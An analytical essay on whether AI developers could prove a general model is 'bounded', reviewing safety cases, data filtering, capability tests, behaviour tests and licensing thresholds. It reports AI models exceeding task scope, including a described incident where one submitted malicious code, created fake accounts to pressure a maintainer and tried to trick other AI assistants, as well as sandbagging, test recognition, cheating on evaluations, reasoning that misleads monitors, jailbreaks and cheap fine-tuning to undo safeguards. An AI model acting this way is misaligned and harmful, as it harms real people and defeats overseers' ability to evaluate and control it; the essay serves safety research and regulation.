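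The post is less convincing on whether developers can reach the zone. Its evidence includes o1, which answered doctoral-level questions but couldn't play perfect tic-tac-toe. In early 2025, that was a reasonable sign that a system can have some abilities without others, but such gaps may close. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), frontier systems have become more autonomous, general and intelligent. The post also concedes that useful abilities are hard to separate from harmful ones in some domains, including medical research and software for life-critical systems.

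The Singapore Consensus treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties to limit, and considers systems with all three the hardest to control. Keep the Future Human, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, sorts safer systems by the same properties. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is general but weak, and AlphaGo is highly capable at one game. Limits on these properties are cruder than a demonstration about a specific weapon, but a regulator could apply them without listing every possible harm.

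*Safe AI should be bounded and multi-agent* instead proposes limiting each agent's capabilities, tools and resources, and getting competence from many agents working together. This has a risk like the one in the three-capability example above, because each agent could pass a test by itself while the group had an ability that no single agent had. Any approval would therefore have to cover the group.

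### Can't, won't or is prevented

To show that a system won't cause a catastrophe, a developer can argue that it is unable to cause one, that safeguards prevent it from doing so, or that it is able to but can be trusted not to. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls these inability, control and trustworthiness arguments, and sets out what each has to establish.

An inability argument starts with a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker. They list plans that users or the AI itself could follow to cause a catastrophe, then design proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those plans could also do. The developer trains the AI on the proxy tasks. If it still fails, and if such training reliably brings out hidden ability, the red team can infer that the AI couldn't carry out the plans either. The inference also requires that the AI doesn't learn the tasks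 later and that the red team is roughly as inventive as the people it imitates. Clymer and colleagues think this last condition could be hard to justify, because testers probably won't discover the best scaffolding for every task.

In a control argument, the developer assumes that the AI could do harm and that some models and users will try as hard as they can to cause it. A red team then attacks the safeguards. For example, a developer might argue that a model with unrestricted internet access could develop a weapon, but that monitoring would stop it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that such a claim also requires that nobody modify the system so that it can use its dangerous capabilities, and that nobody steal its weights, since a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

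In a trustworthiness argument, the developer evaluates the model in a wide variety of circumstances, finds that it behaves as intended, and argues that it will continue to do so. But users may together put far more effort into getting round the model's training than the evaluators did, and an input too rare to appear in any test may still turn up among the huge number of requests the model receives. Clymer and colleagues expect that convincing arguments of this kind will need fundamental advances in research.

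They also describe a fourth kind of argument, for much more powerful systems, in which trusted AI advisers vouch for other AIs. This wouldn't help a developer much under ControlAI's rules, because an adviser would presumably be a found system too, and somebody would first have to show that it was bounded.

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge to answer them, and a user who gets around the refusal can obtain it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* nonetheless puts this training in the same category as a model that is incapable of serious harm however people modify or use it.

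The choice of claim also determines which objections are serious. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety justification for a company it calls RobotCorp and lists the remaining objections, including that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. The paper rates this as a high concern for the claim that the model lacks an ability, because a model that fails on purpose looks harmless. It rates the objection as inapplicable to the control claims, which don't depend on the model being harmless.

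Taken literally, Miotti's definition allows only inability. The brief's phrase "won't use" is broad enough to cover inability, control and trustworthiness, and Miotti moved towards it in the same interview when he said it would be enough to demonstrate that a general system "will not generate this information". His rule on breakout was stricter and allowed only inability or control. He has doubts about training with human feedback, so he would probably not accept good behaviour in tests as proof of trustworthiness. Most plausibly, ControlAI would accept inability and control, and would accept trustworthiness only with better evidence than anyone has now. But the brief doesn't settle this, and a regulator could read it more generously.

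Buhl and colleagues predicted in 2024 that developers would at first rely on inability arguments, which claim that a system can't do something dangerous, and would no longer be able to as their systems became more capable. By Leahy and Alfour's account, Anthropic already can't make that argument about hacking for Claude Mythos. If hacking is on the regulator's list and the regulator accepts only inability arguments, Mythos is unbounded, and no further testing would change that. If the regulator also accepts controls, Anthropic could keep Mythos legal by restricting who uses it and for what.

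### How a developer would build the case

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries adopted them as accidents between the 1960s and 1980s raised doubts about the existing approach, in which a company showed that it had followed a set of design rules. A company could follow every rule without asking how its own plant might fail. In a safety case, the company must argue that the specific plant is safe enough in the conditions it operates in.

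Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketch one for an imaginary AI system:

- **Scope.** The system is a network with a trillion weights that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, ten times ControlAI's licensing threshold. Anyone with a free account can use it, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and for some further training. Once the gains exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.
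- **Objective.** The chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. This is the claim that the rest of the case has to support.
- **Arguments.** The system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The developer divides this into smaller claims, each stating that the system doesn't cross a particular red line.
- **Evidence.** The developer supplies test results, a report from outside red-teamers, a record of how experts chose the red lines, and a forecast of later improvements.

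The sketch is only an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues don't suggest it would be good enough for a real system. But it does show how much depends on the arguments. Test results show that a system failed certain tasks on certain days, and the developer has to explain why this makes a thousand deaths so unlikely.

Developers can leave out the explanation of why their evidence supports their claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published template that goes straight from evidence to the claim that an AI poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. A developer would make the same mistake in Miotti's chemistry example by submitting a list of training documents without explaining why the model couldn't have learned chemistry some other way.

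Their main complaint is that most work on safety cases for frontier AI concerns the moment of release, when the developer argues that a finished system is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. They point out that planes are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash when tested. A proper safety case would begin before training, for example with a decision to change the training so that the model learns less about weapons, and would continue until the developer retires the system. Otherwise it risks becoming what the field calls "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

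This is close to Miotti's complaint about AI developers, and it exposes a weakness in the brief. ControlAI adopted the term "safety case" without requiring the practice that goes with it in aviation or nuclear power. A developer could train a model with no idea what it would be able to do, test it for a few months, and write up the results as a safety case. If the regulator found the argument robust, the system would count as bounded, even though the developer had discovered its abilities only after training it, as developers do today.

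The brief also says that nobody should develop or deploy an AI without a safety case. This seems to demand much more, because before training there is no finished model to test. A developer could argue only from the design, the training data, smaller models and forecasts. Buhl and colleagues describe a workable compromise in which the developer sketches the argument at the design stage, uses the sketch to choose safeguards, collects evidence during training and completes the case before release. Nuclear regulators often comment on such early drafts. ControlAI would still have to say how strong the first draft must be before training can start.

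Safety cases also have critics, who say they give a false sense of assurance because an adequate one is very difficult to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism. They found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

### How sure is sure enough?

ControlAI asks for a "robust" argument but gives no numerical threshold. In established industries, standards such as ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software set how much checking each level of risk requires. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) notes that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much checking is enough.

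They tried to measure confidence in a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 50 independent parts at 99.3% each, confidence in the whole would fall to about 70%. To reduce the total doubt to one in 10,000 with seven parts, the developer could allow a doubt of only about one in 70,000 in each.

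Barrett and colleagues caution that the calculation assumes independent parts that are all necessary. A developer can make the case more reliable by supporting the same claim in several ways. Two independent arguments that are each 90% reliable have a 1% chance of both failing. But two arguments about one AI system will often share an assumption, such as that the model performed as well as it could in the tests, and both can fail if that assumption is wrong.

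It is also unclear where the numbers for each part should come from. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of a panel of human experts, because other people can reproduce the models' estimates. A regulator might hesitate to rely on language models for this, since it exists because nobody can predict what such models will do.

The target for risk is just as unsettled. Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a period of deployment as an example, while the RobotCorp justification uses one in 10,000 and lists as an unresolved objection that nobody derived that figure or assessed how much confidence it deserves. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators tolerate lower probabilities for worse outcomes, as civil aviation does. ControlAI's main concern is extinction, the worst outcome, so on this principle it should ask for a far smaller risk than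 either figure. That would be hard to show, judging by the arithmetic of Barrett and colleagues.

### Whose list, and whose judgement?

In ControlAI's brief, an AI Safety Board defines the thresholds and capabilities, with advice from a Scientific Advisory Group. The brief names only a few prohibited abilities. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the list would cover whatever a jurisdiction considers dangerous or illegal, so the same model could be bounded in one country and unbounded in another.

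Some entries will be difficult to define. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors consider a ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction and conclude that it is hard to state clearly, because whether advice is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows. Instructions for culturing bacteria may be useless to a beginner, routine for a student and the missing step for someone with a half-finished weapon. A developer who has to prove that a model will never give such help needs to know which of these people the regulator has in mind.

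The brief is vaguer about who decides whether a safety case is good enough. The Board can order a shutdown, but ControlAI doesn't say whether the Board, the regulator's staff or an outside body would review the arguments. In other industries the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it and a third party may decide whether to accept it, though sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. Buhl and colleagues think having developers write the case suits AI because they know their systems better than any official. But that knowledge also lets developers choose which tests to describe, and Buhl and colleagues warn that regulators may come to depend on the industry for their information.

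One remedy is to pay people to attack the case. Barrett and colleagues want outside red-teamers to look for flaws in the argument as well as in the model. Clymer and colleagues would have regulators review a "risk case", the best argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case, as if the AI were on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that the risk case's inventors meant it to replace the safety case, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. That history is weak evidence of whether reviewing both cases would work for AI, where reviewers may have much less experience than they do with ships or aircraft. Under ControlAI's burden of proof, the decision would go against the developer if the two cases were equally convincing.

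### When a new ability appears after approval

Developers keep discovering new abilities in their systems after testing ends, so approved systems will sometimes turn out to do things their safety cases ruled out. Under ControlAI's definition, if such a discovery defeats the argument, the system no longer has a safety case, so it is unbounded and illegal from that day, even though neither the system nor its use has changed. The developer would face the same penalties as for any other breach. The brief contains no grace period, no duty to report a discovery and no protection for a developer who reports one promptly. A company that expects to lose its product might therefore prefer not to look for new abilities.

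Researchers have suggested less strict arrangements. Clymer and colleagues propose approving a system for a fixed period, during which auditors would continuously check whether its safety case still holds and could revoke the approval if it doesn't. Buhl and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what would require a new safety case, such as a new way around the safeguards, and to track whether each safeguard works as well in use as the case assumed.

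Britain already has a rule of this kind for spaceflight. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety requirements*, an operator with an accepted safety case has to keep it under review and tell the regulator about any material changes. That wording would be too narrow for AI, because a company that discovers a new ability in an old model hasn't changed anything. The rule would have to cover what developers learn as well as what they change. If the developer has already published the model's weights, withdrawing approval would not remove the copies that other people have downloaded.

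## Can present methods show that a general AI is bounded?

No present method can show that a general AI system will never provide a dangerous ability. A developer seeking approval in late 2026 could still offer evidence that it removed the relevant text before training, that the finished model failed tests of the ability, or that the model behaved well when it had a chance to misbehave. It could also report what researchers found inside the network, or a forecast based on smaller models. Data removal comes closest to what ControlAI asks for, because it is meant to limit what a model can do, not just how it behaves. Miotti himself gives the example of a general model that has never read any chemistry.

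### Removing the data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). They trained one on unfiltered data, and for the others they first removed documents on topics related to biological weapons. To find these, they used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restore those it judged harmless. Screening with the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training.

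O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models still knew with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard question set, so they dropped the questions that other models could get right from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did not get noticeably worse on unrelated subjects.

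The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning fairly well. Fine-tuning is further training, which anyone with a copy of the weights can do. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another safeguard, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful material.

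But filtering gave little protection when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one, because they could use facts in the passage that they had never learned in training. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the passage, so it complements filtering. No model resisted an attacker who combined fine-tuning with a passage.

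For Miotti's chemistry example, this confirms that missing training data doesn't stop a model from using a textbook that someone supplies. A developer could truthfully claim only that its model recalls little chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find the information without the model, so the model may not add much. That is reassuring if the model only repeats what a passage contains, but less so if it can read 50 papers and work out a procedure that none of them gives.

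The experiment was also small by the plan's standards. Each model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, using the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token. ControlAI would require a licence at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 440 times as much.

### How much a filter misses

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to Miotti's example. Anthropic researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training a medium-sized model. Its accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance, but it kept the other two thirds. The unfiltered model was already poor at these questions, so the filter had little to remove, but the result does not prove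 that the filtered model lacked the knowledge.

They could have filtered more aggressively, but the main drawback would have been losing ordinary chemistry and biology, which many customers want. *Beyond Data Filtering*, a December 2025 paper, describes this trade-off as unavoidable because classifiers make mistakes, so a developer must either leave in some dangerous text or take out some useful text. In the paper's experiment on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the strict filter also dropped the articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

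Checking the filter is difficult too. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on sample documents written by a language model. The classifier that scored best did worst in practice. When they added it to the pipeline, the trained model's harmful knowledge went up slightly. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the samples. An auditor who looked only at the classifiers' accuracy would have approved the wrong filter, so a regulator should also ask for a test of the trained model.

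A model can learn from a few stray sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from English documents that quoted a little of it. They therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, because the models they had the budget to train were too weak to show any.

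With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With filtering of whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance.

These factors measure a delay in learning. If the factor of 7,000 also applied to a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the model would know as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. With a factor of 30, it would match an unfiltered model trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The true factors for a run that large might well be higher, because filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew. But a developer would still be claiming that the model is far behind on a subject, and a regulator would have to decide how far behind it must be.

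*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. It also describes a way to avoid training a separate model for each set of permitted subjects. During training, the developer steers what the network learns about a sensitive subject into its own small module, which can later be removed. The researchers tested this in a model with 800 million weights, using virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module worked about as well as never training the model on that subject.

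This could be quite useful to a regulator, because one training run could produce a version with virology for approved laboratories and a version without it for everyone else, each with its own safety justification. The developer would have to show that nobody could put the module back, but Roland and colleagues tested only a limited attacker, one with about half a million tokens for fine-tuning. They expect an attacker with much more data or computation to recover some of the ability, as with ordinary filtering.

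### What it costs to undo a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of that recovery in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of protein sequences, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect was largest in the largest models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI, and cost $47 to $79.

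By one estimate, someone could reverse the Deep Ignorance filter for less than $100. The cost is low because even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the most the filter withstood, use only 305 million tokens, or about one part in 1,800 of the models' training data. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model, which will rule out some people.

Better methods can make removed knowledge more expensive to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also interrupted training with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting it. An attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens to bring a model with 1 billion weights to the level of an unfiltered one. If the same factor applied to the Deep Ignorance models, the attack would still cost less than $2,000.

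A developer that publishes its weights therefore can't rely on missing training data to show that a model is bounded. A developer that keeps them secret has a better case, because it can refuse to fine-tune the model on the forbidden subject, block search results about it and watch for users who paste in the relevant papers. O'Brien and colleagues even see a filtered model's ability to use what it reads as an advantage, since the developer could connect it to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only. But most of these steps are controls, which fit ControlAI's brief better than Miotti's definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering itself works against some abilities, but that high costs and filtering errors make it hard to apply to the huge datasets behind general models.

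### Testing for an ability

A developer can also ask the finished model to do a dangerous task and report that it failed. A success would show that the model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that standard tests cap how much computation an AI agent can use, and that raising the cap changes both its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A customer with a larger budget than the testers might therefore get a more capable system than the one the testers certified.

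UK AISI also found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating makes the scores harder to interpret, because an agent that finds the answer by a shortcut has not shown that it can do the task as intended, though it may have shown a different ability.

The number of tests also matters when a system could produce something forbidden but rarely does. Suppose it does so on a fraction *p* of requests, and that the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*.

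After 300 tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A bound of one in 10,000 requires 30,000 clean tests, and a bound of one in a million requires three million. One failure in *n* tests would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

Testers could ask an AI three million short questions if a computer can mark the answers, but they could not run three million attempts at a week-long laboratory project. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a popular product, because at 100 million requests a day it would mean up to 100 failures daily.

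The bound also applies only to requests like those in the tests, whereas attackers search for requests that work and then share them. UK AISI has built an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards for many different requests. The technique works against the best-defended systems. A test of three million ordinary prompts might include none of these jailbreaks.

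A model's measured failure rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports two searches for break-ins by Anthropic's own models. The first found three in roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, or one in 47,000. The second covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. The rate fell because the second search included many situations in which a break-in was unlikely, not because the models were safer. A developer could lower its failure rate in the same way.

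### Models that recognise a test

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model might hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, UK AISI published an auditing game that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Such methods are hard to validate because researchers can check them only on models they know to be sandbagging, usually ones they have trained to do so. A model that had learned to sandbag by itself might do it differently.

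Clymer and colleagues suggest training the model on similar tasks first, which partly addresses the problem. The fine-tuning attacks in the filtering experiments are useful for the same reason. They test whether the model lacks the knowledge, whereas ordinary questions test only whether it produces it. But a model may also learn the skill during the attack, so if it succeeds afterward, the developer has to work out whether it already had the skill.

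Even without sandbagging, a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that two Claude models, when asked, could tell the institute's sabotage tests from real use. More realistic tests may not solve this. In another UK AISI experiment, an AI agent called OpenClaw, working in an isolated test environment, identified the institute by name despite the staff's countermeasures. It also inferred an operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

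When UK AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research, neither did so spontaneously. But UK AISI said that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that it could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. A developer with the same results could not claim that its model won't sabotage anything.

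### Watching what a model does

Behaviour tests, which support trustworthiness arguments, give a model the chance to do something forbidden and record whether it does. The most detailed recent evidence on such arguments comes from an accident in July 2026, when UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

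In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target uses. It submitted malicious code to a real software project, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. In its reasoning, it treated the maintainer as a simulated character.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether that mistake explained the attack. During long tasks, a model regularly condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information to it. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. Then they let Mythos 5 continue from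 the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet.

Mythos 5 attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. In separate runs, they stopped and asked it about the attack. After about four additions, it usually answered, correctly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. The extra information changed its answers but not its attack rate. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs, a small sample that is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

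A developer therefore can't show that a model is trustworthy by asking it what it would do. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesize that training may have taught the models good judgement about direct questions that doesn't carry over to long, difficult tasks, but they lack the information about the companies' training methods to confirm this.

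Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was fictional, so it may not have meant to harm anyone, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that many of its reasons for thinking so were invalid. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file with instructions for an AI assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Across all the models, every clearly invalid reason they found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue its task. They describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning".

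This is also a problem for control arguments, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may be misled by the model's excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in the models' reasoning when they stopped before doing so.

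| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
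| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged an attack to be wrong or outside its task, which is what a regulator would want. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

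The number of runs also limits what the tests can show. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% implies at least about 300 runs. If Opus 5.5 had a similar number, its observed rate of zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to 1%, or more if runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome.

The study has other limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. It covers only hacking challenges, with the safeguards off. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its output stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. A developer would also normally put the limits of a task in its instructions, and a model may be more likely to follow them there than in a summary. Even so, behaviour tests are good at showing that a safety justification fails. The results for Mythos 5 would give a regulator sound reasons to refuse it unsupervised internet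 access for this kind of work. The results for Opus 5.5 are encouraging, but a regulator could not be as confident in granting it that access.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability could in principle avoid these problems, because an ability that a model hides in its answers might still be detectable in its internal activity. Researchers can already detect some things this way if they know what to look for. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs in about 29% of behaviour-test transcripts that the model was considering whether it was being tested, which its written output did not show.

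But a detector for one thought doesn't list everything a model can do. If a detector for knowledge of nerve agents found nothing, the model might lack that knowledge, or it might store it in a form the detector misses. ControlAI's rule requires the developer to exclude the second possibility.

O'Brien and colleagues came closer to testing whether knowledge is absent. They searched for a change to each filtered model's internal numbers that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same change during the real test. This might bring out any biology hidden in the network. The attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed in a harder format where the model can't compare the answers. They suspect that the change made the models better at guessing and didn't uncover any biology. They had to speculate about the reason even though they had full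 access to the weights and knew exactly what they had removed from the training data.

Interpretability may be more useful before training. Rathi and Radford labelled medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret. Their labels worked better than those from conventional methods, so a developer could use the technique to filter training data better, but would still have to test the trained model.

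### Predicting from smaller models

All the evidence so far requires a trained model, but ControlAI wants licensing to ensure that models are safe "before, during, and after development". Before training, a developer can only forecast. It can train a series of small models, measure how they improve and extend the curve.

This works well for prediction error, the quantity that training reduces. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models' errors on both medical and other text changed predictably with model size. With a large enough series of models, a developer could probably estimate how badly its next model would predict chemistry papers. But Miotti's objection to scaling laws still applies, because no known formula converts that estimate into a forecast of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

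Maiwald and colleagues' results show how a forecast could go wrong. They also tested how well their protein models predicted the effects of mutations. In the models with 8 million, 35 million and 150 million weights, removing viral proteins from the training data had no significant effect on these predictions for viruses. With 650 million weights the effect was significant, and with 3 billion it was nearly twice as large. A developer that had stopped at 150 million would have concluded that the filter made no difference, because the small unfiltered models were too weak for the difference to show. The surprise in this case was welcome, but the weakness of small models can lead to unwelcome surprises too.

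The effect of model size on a safeguard's durability can also differ between kinds of model. Maiwald and colleagues found that attackers needed a larger fraction of the original training data to undo the filter in larger models. Rathi and Radford had found a different trend in their language models. A developer that relied on the wrong trend would misjudge how durable its safeguard was.

The best available forecasts of dangerous abilities extend trends in test results. UK AISI measures how long a hacking task AI systems can complete on their own, and found that the length was doubling every few months. The doubling then became faster, and recent models exceeded the earlier trends. A developer that expects a doubling every six months will predict a fourfold increase in a year, but if the doubling takes four months, the increase is eightfold. The forecast also depends on the choice of test,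 because UK AISI found that raising the cap on computation changes how fast the leading models appear to improve. A developer could allow for this with a wide margin, but it can't determine from past trends how wide the margin should be.

| Method | Claim it can support | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Removing training data | The model recalls much less about a subject than it otherwise would | Filters miss text; the model can use information in the prompt; fine-tuning can restore the ability for under $100 in the cases studied |
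| Testing for an ability | The model failed these tasks, and its failure rate on similar requests is probably below 3/*n* | Better tools or more computation may bring out the ability; attackers choose unusual requests; the model may fail on purpose |
| Watching behaviour | The model did not misbehave in these situations | It may have recognised the test; good answers to questions don't predict its actions during long tasks |
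| Looking inside the network | A particular thought or piece of knowledge is present | Finding nothing doesn't show absence, and no method lists all of a model's abilities |
| Predicting from smaller models | The next model's average prediction error will fall within a certain range | Prediction error doesn't translate into specific abilities, and trends in test results can speed up |

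## How would the licences work, and would the thresholds hold?

No test can yet show that a general AI is bounded, so a regulator needs another way to decide which projects to examine and when to stop them. ControlAI's brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes three separate licences for this purpose, covering training a large model, operating a large data centre and building products on a licensed model. The brief's international, US and British versions all use the same thresholds.

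A Narrow Path already included the licences in 2024. A November 2024 post on Wood's blog, dw2, listed all three among the headings of Phase 0. Neither that post nor Miotti's interview gives thresholds, so it is safest to attribute the numbers only to the 2025 brief.

### What each licence requires

Under ControlAI's plan, a developer would need a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of 2023 and early 2024, at about that level. The applicant's plans for managing risk would have to match the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. If the regulator accepted the plans, training could begin.

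Those plans mostly concern what the developer will do if something goes wrong. The ban on unbounded AI requires evidence about what the model will do, in the form of a safety case. In the US version, ControlAI accidentally reverses that ban by writing that nobody should develop an AI "unless a robust safety case cannot be made".

Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence to operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are, as banks do. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so about 100 reach the threshold. In an 8-bit format the chip is twice as fast, so about 50 are enough. ControlAI doesn't say which format counts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts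 the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 100 would cost roughly $3 million. A university or a mid-sized company could own that many.

The application licence is for developers who build on a licensed model. In the US version, they would have to declare their product's intended purposes and sectors. Approval would be automatic if the product closely resembles one that already has a licence and adds no significant capability. A medical product, for example, would still need the usual medical approvals. ControlAI wants to stop companies from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for only one narrow use.

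A Narrow Path doesn't define a significant upgrade. Giving a licensed model a web browser and the ability to run code leaves its weights unchanged, but may add far more ability than fine-tuning it on legal contracts. Regulators would also have no agreed test to settle the question. When the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed another proposed US framework, it found no agreed methods for evaluating self-improvement, loss of control, or even the ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

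### One developer's path to release

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, the run needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. The company rents 10,000 H100s, which would finish in 28 days if they averaged half their top speed.

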